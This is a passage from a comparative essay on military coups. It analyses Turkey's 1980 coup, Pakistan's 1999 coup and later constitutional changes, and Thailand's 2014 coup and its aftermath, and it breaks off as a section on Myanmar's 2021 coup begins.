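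He does accept a weaker version of the charge, that commanders who regard a coup as an acceptable solution will not look very hard for another one. From September 1979 they spent time planning to take power when they could have been training specialist units or coordinating the martial-law regions. They sent a letter that they did not expect to work and then did little to make it work. They also declined to wait for an election that was due within about a year. Evren justified this by saying that the conflict might have spread into the army, but he also told Tanel Demirel that he had put the coup's chance of success at 98%, which suggests he did not think the army was about to split.

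Violence and deadlock had made the coup almost certain to succeed. Members of parliament were asking Evren to step in, and ordinary citizens were writing to him with the same request. As in the worked example earlier, a coup this likely to succeed can attract even officers whom nobody is threatening.

### What the coup produced

The junta dissolved parliament, banned the parties and detained their leaders. It called itself the National Security Council, which is also the English name of the older advisory body. In November 1982, about 92% of voters approved its new constitution in a referendum that was far from free, and Evren became president for seven years. The other four commanders formed a council to advise him.

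Under the 1961 constitution, the Security Council had offered the cabinet its views, but the new constitution required ministers to give priority to the council's decisions. Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* follows Cizre in calling the result a double-headed system, led by both an elected government and the Security Council. It describes the period after the coup as the peak of military tutelage in Turkey.

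The junta allowed three parties to run in the November 1983 elections. It had created two of them, but the third, led by Turgut Özal, won. Ülgül and Demir report that Özal went on to appoint his own candidate as chief of staff against the military's wishes and put a civilian in charge of the intelligence agency. Süleyman Demirel had not dared to do this in 1980, but Özal did it without suffering a coup.

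### Order or privilege

The officers justified the coup as a response to disorder. Evren (1980), in *Chairman of the Military Chiefs of Staff General Kenan Evren's radio address*, told the country that the organs of the state had stopped functioning and that the parties were too intransigent to agree on how to save it. According to Esen, earlier scholars likewise thought that Turkish officers intervened mainly to restore order and protect the secular state, but a more critical group emerged after the army forced out an Islamist-led government in 1997. These critics pointed out that the military gained institutional privileges from each coup, and they concluded that it was gradually building tutelage over the whole political system.

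The critics are right about the results, but the results are poor evidence of why the generals acted. Tanel Demirel makes this point against a different theory, that they acted to impose the free-market programme of January 1980. Military rule did make the programme easier to carry out, but an elected government had introduced it, and its architects resigned in 1982 while the generals were still in power. He is also unconvinced that the officers acted on behalf of the United States, although he thinks American attitudes made the coup easier. The same caution should apply to the army's privileges, because an army that seized power purely to stop the killing could still have written itself a more favourable constitution afterwards.

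What the officers wanted before they took power would be better evidence, and some record of it survives. Evren kept a notebook with 103 things to do after the coup, including limiting civil liberties, abolishing the senate, reducing the powers of the constitutional court and ending much of the universities' autonomy. This goes well beyond restoring order, but the items that Tanel Demirel reports are about remaking the country's politics, and none concerns the army's budget or promotions. They suggest that the officers had firm ideas about how Turkey should be governed and an opportunity to act on them. In a separate article, *The Turkish military's decision to intervene* (2003), Demirel emphasizes the same combination, arguing that the army saw itself as the true guardian of the state and so found a coup easy to justify once terrorism seemed to threaten the republic.

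Esen objects that both camps treat the army as a single actor with one purpose. His evidence comes mainly from the 1960s and early 1970s, when factions fought one another openly, and it applies less well to 1980, when the whole high command moved together. Even so, a staff report in March 1980 warned that junior officers might act on their own if the generals delayed. The generals could have lost control of the army, but the threat came from these officers, not from the government.

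Turkey in 1980 is a poor fit for the claim that armies seize power when civilians try to take authority back, because no reform was coming that would have weakened the officers, and their formal powers were growing. The case does show a limit of vetoes. The generals had good means of stopping a government from acting, but in 1980 they wanted politicians to pass laws, form a coalition and elect a president. A veto could not make politicians do these things, and the letter had not persuaded them.

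## Pakistan 1999: the dismissal of an army chief

Pakistan's generals once had a lawful way to end a government, which Turkey's lacked in 1980. From 1985 to 1997 the constitution allowed the president to dissolve the National Assembly, which also brought down the government, and a president who did so could usually count on the army's support. Elected politicians abolished this power in April 1997, and the army took over the country thirty months later. The case therefore bears on whether civilians make a coup more likely by taking away an army's less drastic powers.

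### Dismissal by presidential order

In 1985, General Zia-ul-Haq, who had ruled since his own coup in 1977, obtained the power to dissolve the assembly as one of his conditions for reviving parliament. Article 58(2)(b) let the president use this power if he judged that the government could no longer function in accordance with the constitution. An election had to follow, but a caretaker government ran the country until then.

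Zia used the article in May 1988, three months before he died in an air crash. His civilian successors used it three more times, against Benazir Bhutto in 1990, Nawaz Sharif in 1993 and Bhutto again in 1996. The charge in the 1990s was corruption, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pakistan’s Constitution*. This suited the army, because no general had to break the law or run the economy, and voters could be relied on to elect someone else, though senior officers sometimes helped the other side. In a 2012 ruling, republished as *Asghar Khan Case Judgment* (2020), the Supreme Court found that the army chief and the head of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the main military spy agency, had helped to fund Bhutto's opponents in the election that followed her first dismissal. An alliance of nine parties won that election, and Sharif became prime minister.

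The article did not always work. When the president used it to dismiss Sharif in April 1993, the Supreme Court reinstated him within weeks. Sharif and the president were then deadlocked until July, when the army chief, General Abdul Waheed Kakar, persuaded both to resign. The generals could therefore force a resignation even when the constitutional route failed.

### Did the missing power cause the coup?

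Sharif won a huge majority in February 1997. On 1 April parliament passed the Thirteenth Amendment by 190 votes to none in the lower house and 79 to none in the upper. The amendment abolished the president's power to dismiss governments. MEED's *PAKISTAN* (1997) reported that the same bill also required the president to get the prime minister's approval to appoint the heads of the armed forces, which gave Sharif a say over who commanded the army.

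The Supreme Court of Pakistan supported the claim that this led to the coup. In *Syed Zafar Ali Shah and others versus General Pervez Musharraf* (2000), it upheld the coup and remarked that the situation could have been avoided if Article 58(2)(b) had still been in force. On this view, the president would have dismissed Sharif and called an election, and the army would not have seized power.

The judges had reasons to say so. In January 2000 the new military government had ordered them to swear a fresh oath, and the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2002) records that six members of the Supreme Court lost their posts for refusing. Dawn reported that one of them, Chief Justice Saiduzzaman Siddiqui, who had his own grievance, later argued that the court that decided the case was not the Supreme Court of the 1973 constitution. The legal reasoning also depended on the article's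 absence. The judges relied on the doctrine of state necessity, under which a court may validate an illegal act if, among other conditions, no other remedy existed. If the president could have dismissed Sharif lawfully, the army's defence would have been much weaker.

Events between 1997 and 1999 also count against the claim. The army let the amendment pass. In December 1997 the chief justice, who was feuding with Sharif, tried to suspend it, which would have given President Farooq Leghari his power back. The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, declined to support the chief justice and Leghari, and Leghari resigned. Sharif's ally Rafiq Tarar then became president. Even if Article 58(2)(b) had remained intact, the president entitled to use it in October 1999 would have owed his office to Sharif.

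A narrower version of the claim, about the power to appoint the army chief rather than the power to dismiss governments, fits the events better. Before 1997, a president could refuse a prime minister who wanted a new army chief. Afterwards, Sharif could expect to make the change himself, and his attempt to do so set off the coup.

### Karamat leaves, Musharraf arrives

In early October 1998, General Karamat gave a lecture at the Naval War College in Lahore. According to Hassan Abbas, in *How did Musharraf depose Nawaz Sharif?*, Karamat made slighting remarks about politicians and argued for a national security council to help the government form policy. Turkey's officers had sat on such a council since the 1960s. Sharif treated the speech as interference. Within days Karamat resigned, about three months before the end of his term, and the army did not move troops in response.

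Sharif replaced him with General Pervez Musharraf, passing over more senior officers. Musharraf recalls in his memoir, according to a Business Standard review, that he was summoned by telephone to the prime minister's house late one evening and ordered not to tell even his chief. A year later Sharif used much the same secrecy to replace Musharraf.

The two men fell out over Kargil. In the spring of 1999 Indian forces discovered that Pakistani troops and militants had occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. The fighting went on until July, when Sharif flew to Washington and agreed with President Clinton that Pakistan would pull back.

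Sharif said he had known nothing of the operation, and Bhat, summarising Musharraf's memoir, writes that this denial caused the biggest rift between them. According to Dawn, Musharraf maintained that Sharif had been involved throughout the planning and that the withdrawal was a capitulation to Clinton. Both men were explaining a damaging retreat for which someone had to take the blame. A review in The Daily Star (2006) called the Kargil chapter a monstrous example of Musharraf's partiality and warned readers unfamiliar with Pakistan not to trust the book completely.

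The quarrel was dangerous whoever was right, because an inquiry could have ended Musharraf's career, and two of the generals who had planned the operation with him now held the most important posts for any move on the capital. Lieutenant General Mohammed Aziz Khan ran the general staff, and Lieutenant General Mahmud Ahmed commanded the corps at Rawalpindi, next to Islamabad.

In mid-September Musharraf discussed Sharif with the corps commanders, the generals who led the army's main field formations. Brown Pundits' *Musharraf’s Coup. October 1999*, a footnoted essay, gives the fullest account of the meeting. The commanders thought poorly of Sharif's performance but said they could not remove him without reasonable cause. The army had already accepted the early removal of one chief, but when Musharraf then asked what the commanders would do if Sharif tried to sack him, they said they would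 not allow it.

Sharif seemed to make peace. Late that month he confirmed Musharraf as both army chief and chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, with a term running to 2001, but dismissed him about two weeks later.

### 12 October 1999

Musharraf was returning from an official visit to Sri Lanka that day on a scheduled airliner with nearly 200 people on board. At about 5 p.m., while he was still out of the country, Sharif dismissed him and named the head of the ISI, Lieutenant General Ziauddin Butt, as army chief. State television broadcast the news. The officers who controlled the troops refused to accept the change. Dawn lists them as Aziz Khan, Mahmud Ahmed, the director of military operations, the corps commander in Karachi and the head of 111 Brigade, the unit stationed closest to the government's offices.

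Soldiers took over the television headquarters in Islamabad around 7 p.m., according to CPJ's *Pakistan army takes over state television and radio* (1999), and broadcasts stopped soon afterwards. Mobile telephones stopped working across the country. Two lieutenant colonels secured the prime minister's and the president's houses, and Sharif was soon in detention.

Musharraf's aircraft was due in Karachi just before 7 p.m. On Sharif's instructions, controllers closed the airport to it and told the pilot to leave Pakistani airspace, although he did not have the fuel to go far. The pilot turned towards a smaller airfield inland. By then troops from the Karachi corps were seizing the airport, and they called the aircraft back. It landed at about 7:50 p.m. By Musharraf's account, it had about seven minutes of fuel left.

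All channels were back on the air by 10:20 p.m., and Musharraf addressed the country in the early hours. The proclamation reproduced by Past Daily presents the takeover as a decision by the service chiefs and corps commanders that Musharraf carried out. On 14 October the army suspended the assemblies and put the constitution in abeyance. Musharraf now called himself chief executive and left President Tarar in office for the time being.

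### How much was planned?

Musharraf described the coup as a reaction, and in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), he titled the relevant chapters "The Conspiracy" and "The Countercoup". Hussain (2019) notes in *The Last Coup* that the generals tended to like the word "countercoup". The word implies that Sharif broke the rules first. By the definition used here, however, the army's takeover was the only coup that day, because a prime minister who sacks a general does not remove the sitting government.

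Other participants say the preparations began earlier. Shahid Aziz, the director of military operations in 1999, later published a memoir which, according to Outlook India's *Nelson’s Late Triple One*, confirms that standing orders for a coup existed before Musharraf left for Sri Lanka. Shahid Khaqan Abbasi, who ran the national airline, told Dawn that the coup was under way before Musharraf's flight took off. Abbasi is a poor witness on this point. He was Sharif's ally, and the new government prosecuted both of them for hijacking over the diverted aircraft, so he had a reason to deny that the diversion caused the coup. Aziz's evidence is better because it implicates himself, though he had turned against Musharraf, a relative, by the time he wrote.

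Accounts from opposing sides are more persuasive where they agree. Dawn's *Book verifies Sharif’s version of coup* (2006) found that Musharraf's memoir confirmed many details in a book giving Sharif's side. Standing orders are also partly compatible with Musharraf's story, because if the commanders agreed in September to resist a dismissal, somebody had to work out in advance how to do it. Most likely, there was a conditional plan, which Sharif's announcement triggered. This would also explain how five senior officers in two cities reached the same decision within a couple of hours while their chief was in the air.

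### The army's interest and Musharraf's

Musharraf's case shows, to some degree, all the expected signs of a coup driven by a commander's ambition. His own dismissal triggered the coup. In September, his corps commanders had refused to act against Sharif on general grounds alone. Musharraf made himself president in 2001 and remained army chief until late 2007.

The other officers followed because control over who led the army was a reserved domain that mattered more to them than any single budget. Ambition does not explain their choice, since with Musharraf out of reach, at least some of them could have congratulated Butt and kept their jobs. The condition they had set in September would have applied to any army chief. If a prime minister could remove two chiefs in a year, every later chief and every general hoping for the post would know that a chief's tenure depended on pleasing politicians.

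The Supreme Court went further and found that Sharif had tried to politicise the army and create dissension in it, and that if he had succeeded, its factions would have fought a civil war. This finding helped the judges explain why sacking one man endangered the state. It has some basis, since two generals claimed the same command for a few hours, but almost nobody obeyed Butt, and the army was not close to splitting.

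Aziz Khan and Mahmud Ahmed had a more specific motive, since both had planned Kargil and could expect a new chief to replace them. Their interests lay between Musharraf's and the army's, and the coup might have failed without them. Personal survival probably explains why the coup's leaders acted when they did and with such energy, while the defence of the chief's office explains why the rest of the army went along. The evidence for the army's motive is thin, because it comes largely from one reported meeting whose participants had good reason to recall acting on principle.

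### Why the first removal worked

Karamat chose not to fight. He had three months left to serve, he had publicly embarrassed the government, and he had shown in 1997 that he did not want the army involved in the politicians' quarrels. Musharraf stood to lose at least two years in the post and had reason to fear an inquiry.

Sharif was also weaker the second time. In October 1998 he still had the prestige of the nuclear tests, and the opposition was in disarray. A year later, the Kargil conflict had damaged his standing, the economy was failing, and an alliance of parties was demanding that he leave office. Few people came out to defend him.

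The first removal made the second harder. It might have been a one-off response to an indiscreet speech, but it raised the officers' estimate of how likely a second was and gave them a year to decide how to respond. This created a commitment problem, because Sharif's promise of a term to 2001 had little credibility after he removed Karamat. His secrecy suggests that he expected resistance, but he announced the change before securing the loyalty of any commander with troops near the capital, which was the dangerous order in the earlier worked example.

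With only two removals to compare, nobody can say which of these differences decided the matter.

### The power returns and goes again

The court that validated the coup warned that prolonged involvement in civil affairs risked politicising the army, but Musharraf stayed in power for almost nine years. Outlook India's *Controlled Democracy* reported that his constitutional package of 2002 restored the president's power to dissolve the assembly and let him appoint the service chiefs after consulting a National Security Council. Karamat had lost his job for proposing such a council. Dawn reported that the lawyer A. K. Dogar argued in court in September 2002 that the restored power to dissolve the assembly would hang over future parliaments like a sword of Damocles.

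Musharraf resigned in 2008, when a newly elected coalition was preparing to impeach him. In April 2010 parliament passed the Eighteenth Amendment, which again removed the president's discretion to dismiss a government. It also barred the courts from validating the overthrow of the constitution, as they had done in 2000.

This is the best available test of the idea that removing a lesser instrument leaves a coup as the only one, and the evidence goes against it. More than sixteen years have passed without a coup. Without a dismissal clause, the army could still work through allies in the courts and parliament. Supreme Court rulings removed prime ministers in 2012 and 2017 (the second was Sharif, in office for the third time), and Imran Khan lost a confidence vote in 2022 after quarrelling with the army over who should run the ISI. How far officers steered each of these events is disputed.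 Firstpost's *Death sentence to General Musharraf isn’t end of military rule in Pakistan*, an opinion piece, argues that politicians had learned to let the generals veto policy.

### A chief whom no prime minister can sack

The Twenty-seventh Amendment became law on 13 November 2025, five days after the cabinet approved it. It makes the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of all the defence forces as well. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) lets a field marshal keep his rank and uniform for life and gives him the same immunity from prosecution as the president. It calls field marshals "national heroes" and allows their removal only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a formal charge or proof of incapacity, at least a week's notice and the votes of two thirds of both houses sitting together. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s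 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) points out that a simple majority is enough to remove a prime minister. The amendment also bars courts from questioning any constitutional amendment on any ground.

Parliament also restarted Munir's term, which now runs to 2030. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed another law, the Defence Forces Act, while the opposition walked out. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act 2010* (2026) reports that the act gives the chief of defence forces operational command of all three services. He can also retire or dismiss personnel, except those who hold posts under the constitution's article on military command, such as the heads of the navy and air force.

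These provisions seem almost designed to prevent a dismissal like the one on 12 October 1999. A prime minister could no longer dismiss Munir in an afternoon, and a lawful attempt would give Munir days of warning. A general who seemed willing to replace him, as Butt was in 1999, could be retired first.

Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, argues that Munir does not need to copy earlier coup leaders because he dominates from inside the civilian institutions, and that this system is already proving more durable. The system does have advantages abroad. When the UN human rights chief criticised the 27th Amendment, Pakistan's foreign ministry could reply that two thirds of parliament had adopted it (Syed 2025, *'Respect sovereign decisions': FO rebukes UN's concerns over 27th Amendment*), a defence Musharraf did not have in 1999. But one year is too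 short to show that the system is more durable, since Zia and Musharraf each ruled for about a decade.

The history of Article 58(2)(b) is a reason to doubt that the new guarantees will last. Generals put it into the constitution twice, and each time civilians removed it after the general concerned was dead or isolated. The new guarantees could also be repealed, and the ban on judicial review that protects them would protect their repeal too. They are also unusually personal, since they attach to a rank that only Munir holds.

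The civilians also gained from the amendment. Chatham House cites reports that Sharif's party, now led in government by his brother Shehbaz, agreed to it only after the military guaranteed the survival of the party's shaky government, while President Asif Ali Zardari received immunity for life. Both sides have something to lose if the bargain breaks down, which may protect Munir better than the amendment's wording does. But the bargain is with the parties now in office. Khan is in prison, and his party would have little reason to honour it. The next general election is due in 2029, a year before Munir's term ends.

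## Thailand 2014: a coup after courts and protests had weakened the government

On 7 May 2014 Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, and nine of her ministers. The same court had already blocked her party's main constitutional reform and annulled a general election, and a lower court had taken away most of her government's emergency powers. Fifteen days later the army seized power from the remaining cabinet. This coup is hard to explain if officers turn to coups only when milder measures fail, because the milder measures seemed to be working.

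### What the 2006 coup left behind

Yingluck's older brother, Thaksin Shinawatra, made his fortune in telecommunications and won landslide elections in 2001 and 2005, relying more and more on poorer voters in the north and northeast. In office he intimidated critical journalists, co-opted watchdog agencies and tried to promote his friends and classmates in the armed forces. The army overthrew him in September 2006, after months of street protests, and held an election fifteen months later. *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert 2019), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with officers and politicians, describes in detail how the army changed the rules before that election.

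The 2007 constitution replaced a fully elected Senate with one of 150 members. Voters chose 76 of them, one for each province, and a panel of seven judges and agency heads appointed the other 74. The Senate helped choose the members of those courts and agencies, so the two groups could keep appointing each other, and the prime minister had no say. The Constitutional Court could dissolve a party if it found one of the party's executives guilty of electoral fraud.

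The army's main gain was control over promotions. Governments had previously approved the appointment of generals, but the defence law of 2008, one of the junta's last acts, required the approval of a seven-member committee. Five seats went to the heads of the army, navy and air force, the supreme commander and the defence ministry's top official, and two went to ministers. The officers thus created a reserved domain while they held power by force.

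### A veto with several owners

The army shared the other vetoes with institutions such as the courts, whose judges were useful to the officers but did not simply take orders from them. In May 2007 a tribunal the junta had set up dissolved Thaksin's party and banned 111 of its executives from politics for five years. According to the political scientist Duncan McCargo, whom Panduprasert cites, the ruling was harsher than the junta's leader had expected and went against King Bhumibol's wishes.

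The monarchy's role is harder to document, because Thai law punishes insults to the royal family and limits open discussion of it. Thai officers regard protecting the monarchy as their first duty, and coup leaders seek the king's endorsement. Prem Tinsulanonda, a retired general who headed the king's Privy Council, told the American ambassador that Thaksin had to learn he was "the manager of the shop, not the owner", according to a leaked cable that Crisis Group quotes. But in April 2006, when Thaksin's opponents asked the king to appoint a prime minister, he called the idea undemocratic and irrational.

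In 2008, the system let those who controlled it remove Thaksin's allies from power without a coup. The allies had won the December 2007 election under a new party name. Within a year, the Constitutional Court forced two of their prime ministers from office and dissolved the party. A later president of the court acknowledged that the dissolution was an expedient to end the turmoil. Three generals, including the future coup leader Prayuth Chan-ocha, reportedly persuaded a faction of Thaksin's MPs to change sides, and the opposition leader, Abhisit Vejjajiva, became prime minister.

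### Yingluck and the promotions committee

Thaksin's next party, Pheu Thai, won 265 of the 500 seats in July 2011 with Yingluck as its candidate. Crisis Group reports an alleged arrangement under which she could stay in office if her party deferred to the monarchy and left the armed forces alone. That year she told an American diplomat that she was working hard to win over the military.

Her government made two moves on promotions. In 2012 its supporters tried to amend the defence law (Saiyasombut 2012, *Thai army reshuffle*). In mid-2013 Yingluck made herself defence minister, which gave her a seat on the committee, and filled the vacant post of deputy defence minister. *Thailand's Latest Cabinet Reshuffle* (Saiyasombut 2013) described this as an attempt to shift the balance of power, though the military side still had the majority. Abhisit accused her of trying to influence the annual promotions.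 The World Socialist Web Site (2013), a partisan outlet relaying the Bangkok Post's sources, reported that Prayuth, by then the army chief, had agreed to her taking the post.

In July 2013 someone leaked a recording in which Thaksin and the new deputy minister, General Yuthasak Sasiprapha, apparently discussed how to compensate Prayuth for not objecting to an amnesty. If the recording is genuine, they were trying to secure the army's consent rather than curb its power.

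### From the amnesty bill to the coup

On 1 November 2013 the lower house passed an amnesty for cases arising from political conflict since 2004. It would have covered Thaksin's 2008 conviction for abuse of power and allowed him to return from exile. It would also have covered the murder charges that Abhisit and his former deputy, Suthep Thaugsuban, faced over the army's suppression of protests in 2010, in which more than 90 people died. The bill took nothing from the army and would have protected the officers involved in the suppression. But it infuriated people across the political spectrum, including Thaksin's own supporters, and the government abandoned it within days.

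A second proposal did threaten the shared veto. Pheu Thai wanted voters to elect every senator, which would have ended the system in which the Senate, the courts and the agencies helped choose one another's members. The Constitutional Court struck down the amendment on 20 November. Pheu Thai rejected the court's authority to rule on it, and the party's opponents took that rejection as proof that the government had lost its legitimacy.

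Suthep gave up his seat in parliament to lead the protests, and their aim changed from stopping the amnesty to replacing the government. He called for an appointed assembly to carry out reforms for up to two years before any election. Yingluck instead dissolved parliament on 9 December and called an election for 2 February. Abhisit's party boycotted it, and 28 constituencies held no vote after protesters disrupted registration and polling. On 21 March the Constitutional Court annulled the election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day, in a decision that did not mention the people who had prevented this.

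The case that ended Yingluck's premiership on 7 May concerned security appointments outside the army. The court ruled that she had abused her power in 2011 by transferring the head of the National Security Council, a move that allowed her former brother-in-law to become national police chief.

A caretaker cabinet stayed in office and pressed for a new election. At 3 a.m. on 20 May, Prayuth declared martial law but said this was not a coup. He then summoned party leaders, protest leaders and senior officials to negotiate. On 22 May he asked the caretaker justice minister whether the cabinet would resign to make way for an appointed government. When the minister refused, Prayuth said, "I'm sorry, but I must seize power." Some of those present thought he was joking.

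### Why the rulings were not enough

The narrow version of the commitment argument, in which an army stages a coup to protect its own reserved domain, explains the 2014 coup poorly. Attempts to influence military promotions had achieved little, and by May 2014 there was no parliament to pass a law curbing the army.

The threat explanation fits the coup better if the threat was to all the vetoes that officers shared with judges, senators and the palace. Thaksin's parties had won every general election since 2001. The courts could remove a prime minister, but voters would then elect another from the same camp, and a government that kept winning might eventually succeed in changing the Senate. Promises of restraint from Yingluck would not have bound her successors.

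In 2008 the generals could look for MPs willing to change sides, but in May 2014 no parliament was sitting. A new government could come only from an election, which Pheu Thai would probably have won, or from the caretaker cabinet agreeing to stand aside. The previous December, a legal scholar sympathetic to the protests had explained that they aimed to create a political vacuum that an appointed government could fill. The court rulings nearly created one, but the remaining ministers refused to leave. As in Turkey in 1980, vetoes could not by themselves produce a new government.

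Panduprasert says it is not clear why a coup was necessary. He suggests that the judges had intervened so often that their rulings were losing respect, and that another "judicial coup" might have permanently discredited the courts. Pheu Thai's defiance in November 2013 supports this. If he is right, measures short of a coup can lose their effect with repeated use, and their success in 2008 partly explains why they were weaker in 2014.

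The officers had also learned from 2006. Many of Thaksin's critics thought the earlier junta had wasted its chance by leaving after little more than a year, while his electoral machine was still intact. Prayuth said in April 2014 that if the army came out this time, it would definitely not go back. On this reading, he seized power to replace the vetoes of 2007 with stronger ones rather than to defend them.

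The coup was also unlikely to fail. An officer close to the junta told Panduprasert that the 2006 coup had nearly led to a firefight with troops loyal to Thaksin, whereas the planning in 2014 left no room for resistance. The generals were less sure that their own side would stay loyal. A lawyer who helped draft the interim constitution defended the junta leader's unlimited powers by warning that there might otherwise be a counter-coup.

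### Succession, disorder and Thaksin

Several scholars see the royal succession as central to the coup. King Bhumibol was 86 and in poor health, and Chachavalpongpun (2015) argues that the traditional elites, including the military, intervened because the transition was near and Thaksin's family had become too powerful. The Conversation's *Oddly timed Thai coup a sign of trouble in military and monarchy* adds that Thaksin had apparently courted the crown prince, whom many in the elite distrusted. If so, the officers had reason to act before the king died, without knowing when that would be, because whoever governed at his death could influence the transition and the officers' place in the new reign.

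This would explain why they could not wait for the next court ruling. But Crisis Group reports a rumour that the amnesty was part of a secret bargain among Thaksin, the military and people in the palace to ensure a smooth succession. Fear about the succession can therefore explain both a deal with Thaksin and a coup against his sister, which makes the theory hard to test. The king died in October 2016, but the junta did not hold an election until March 2019, so it clearly wanted more than to be in power when the succession took place.

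Prayuth's approaching retirement may also have mattered. He had become army chief in October 2010, four years before the mandatory retirement age, so he was due to leave at the end of September 2014. The coup came four months earlier, and he was prime minister for the next nine years. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of ambition, and it does not by itself explain why the other commanders supported him.

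Prayuth said he had to prevent bloodshed. According to Sombatpoonsiri (2017), the junta justified the coup mainly by citing the decade of conflict in which one protest movement after another tried to bring down the government. Tejapira (2016) describes the coup as the bureaucracy's attempt to hold the state together while two political camps fought to a stalemate. The deadlock was real and the violence was serious, with 28 deaths and more than 800 injuries in under six months, though it was far less deadly than in Turkey before the 1980 coup.

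The army's own conduct also complicates the explanation that it staged the coup because of disorder. It left the protests mostly to the police until March, although the protesters were blocking an election. Police arrested several armed servicemen at or near the protest sites, some of whom seemed to be there to guard the protesters. After the coup, Suthep reportedly claimed that he and Prayuth had been discussing how to depose Thaksin's allies since 2010. Prayuth denied it, and Suthep had an obvious interest in claiming some of the credit. Panduprasert interprets the long delay as a mixture of reluctance and careful preparation, which is also plausible. Whatever the army intended, it did not try very hard to protect the election that could have ended the deadlock.

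*Why democracy struggles* (Farrelly 2013), written before the crisis, describes a Thai "coup culture" that successive generations have reproduced. This culture helps explain why a coup was thinkable and why so many professionals were willing to serve the junta, but it does little to explain why a coup happened in May 2014 and not in 2012.

Fear of Thaksin's return fits the sequence of events well, since the amnesty bill set off the mass protests. It looks weaker as an explanation of what the officers wanted, because in 2023 parties linked to the coup leaders went into government with Pheu Thai, and Thaksin flew home on the day parliament chose Pheu Thai's candidate as prime minister. By then, though, he was no longer the most threatening politician in the country.

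### A Senate that could choose the prime minister

Under the 2017 constitution, the Senate could obstruct a government, as the courts had in 2014, and could also help install one. For the constitution's first five years, 250 senators chosen by the junta voted with the 500 elected MPs to select the prime minister, and the commanders of the armed forces held Senate seats by right. A party that opposed the army needed 376 votes when all 750 members were present, while the army's candidate could begin with 250. The Senate helped keep Prayuth in office after the 2019 election. Changing the constitution also required the consent of a third of the senators. Voters still elected the whole lower house, so Transparency International (2021) overstates the case when it describes parliament as being under military control.

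Move Forward, a young reformist party, came first in the May 2023 election with 151 seats and assembled a coalition with 312. Its programme threatened the army's reserved domains far more directly than anything Yingluck had attempted. According to Fulcrum's *Pheu Thai's Military Reforms*, the party wanted to abolish the seven-member promotions committee, reduce the Defence Council to an advisory role and close military courts except in wartime. It also wanted to soften the law against insulting the monarchy.

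Only 13 senators voted for Move Forward's leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, and he fell about fifty votes short of becoming prime minister. Pheu Thai then left the coalition and formed a government with parties close to the generals. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward over its proposal on the monarchy.

The army therefore faced a much greater threat in 2023 than in 2014 but did not attempt a coup. The commitment account predicts this if officers expect measures short of a coup to keep the chance of reform low. This one comparison cannot confirm the account, because Bangkok was also much calmer in 2023 and a coup against a party that had just won an election would have been riskier. *Returning Soldiers to the Barracks* (2017) had urged the next elected government to make military reform its first priority. Move Forward's exclusion from government shows that this advice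 is weak when the army's allies help decide who governs.

### Attempts to make a coup harder

Pheu Thai was far more cautious in office. Prayuth's outgoing government had already chosen the generals for the October 2023 promotions (ISEAS 2023). The new prime minister, Srettha Thavisin, promised to "develop" the armed forces, avoiding the word "reform". His defence minister, Sutin Klungsang, was a civilian, but Thai PBS World's *The failed pledge to reform the military* points out that he was surrounded by Prayuth's men. In August 2024, the Constitutional Court removed Srettha over a ministerial appointment, and Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn replaced him. That year's promotions were also outside Thaksin's control, according to ISEAS (2024).

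Sutin did propose one notable change in April 2024, when he asked the Defence Council to approve a law that would let the prime minister suspend officers suspected of planning a coup. Bangkok Post's *Council gives PM nod to suspend any coup plotters* reports that the council agreed and later passed an amended draft. The generals seemed more worried about promotions. Bangkok Post's *Generals fear looser grip on reshuffles* describes commanders trying to find out whether the proposal would alter the seven-member committee.

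In December 2024 Prayut Siripanich, a Pheu Thai MP, went further by proposing a bill to give the cabinet a say over senior appointments, but he soon offered to withdraw it for revision, according to The Nation's *National Defence Organisation Act to undergo further revisions* (2024). In 2013 he had proposed the changes that turned a limited amnesty into the sweeping one.

The courts remained active, and in August 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Paetongtarn over a leaked telephone call in which she had criticised a Thai army commander to Cambodia's former leader, Hun Sen. Anutin Charnvirakul succeeded her. His party, Bhumjaithai, began as the faction of Thaksin's MPs who changed sides in 2008, and it is the largest party in government after the general election of 8 February 2026. *Weekly Insight #46* (Rattanarojmongkol, 2026) gives Anutin's coalition 292 seats and the opposition 207,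 with a censure vote due on 11 December.

Voters also decided in February whether to begin replacing the 2017 constitution. By June the argument was over who should write the new one. Prachatai (2026), a Thai news site, reports that three Constitutional Court judges discussed this privately with a parliamentary committee. The judges thought voters could elect the whole drafting assembly but not the committee that would write the text. Move Forward's successor, the People's Party, then had to consider whether to revise its own plan, so the court influenced the reform while it was still only a proposal.

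The army may no longer be the main beneficiary of the Senate. The junta's senators left in 2024, and their successors cannot vote on the prime minister, but they still have a say over constitutional amendments and appointments to the courts and agencies. Candidates for the new Senate chose the members from among themselves. In *Where We Stand on the Senate Collusion Case*, Lohatepanont (2026) describes allegations of bribery and of bloc voting under partisan direction, and calls the case the biggest threat to the government. The Election Commission ruled on the case on 14 September 2026, and 77 people face charges, according to *Election Commission Rules on Senate Collusion* (Kim, 2026). If the allegations are true, a civilian political network now controls a veto that the generals designed for themselves.

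Reform of the defence law has continued under Anutin. Thairath Online's *Parliament Approves 2nd-3rd Readings of Defense Ministry Bill Draft by Cabinet* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the lower house passed the cabinet's bill on the administration of the defence ministry. Two MPs who had reserved their opinions insisted that the civilian government must have authority over the military.

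A power to suspend plotters, such as the one Sutin proposed, would help most against a small conspiracy that loyal commanders were willing to stop. It would have done little in May 2014, when the army chief was the plotter and the other service chiefs joined his junta. Suspending a commander who still controlled the troops could also provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, as Sharif's lawful dismissal of Musharraf did in Pakistan.

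## Myanmar 2021: a coup by a force whose vetoes still worked

Myanmar's army held its main veto directly, through serving officers who sat in parliament and answered to the commander-in-chief, whereas Thailand's officers shared their vetoes with judges and senators. In March 2020 Myanmar's military members of parliament and their allies blocked every proposal that would have reduced the army's powers. On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the government whose party had made the proposals.

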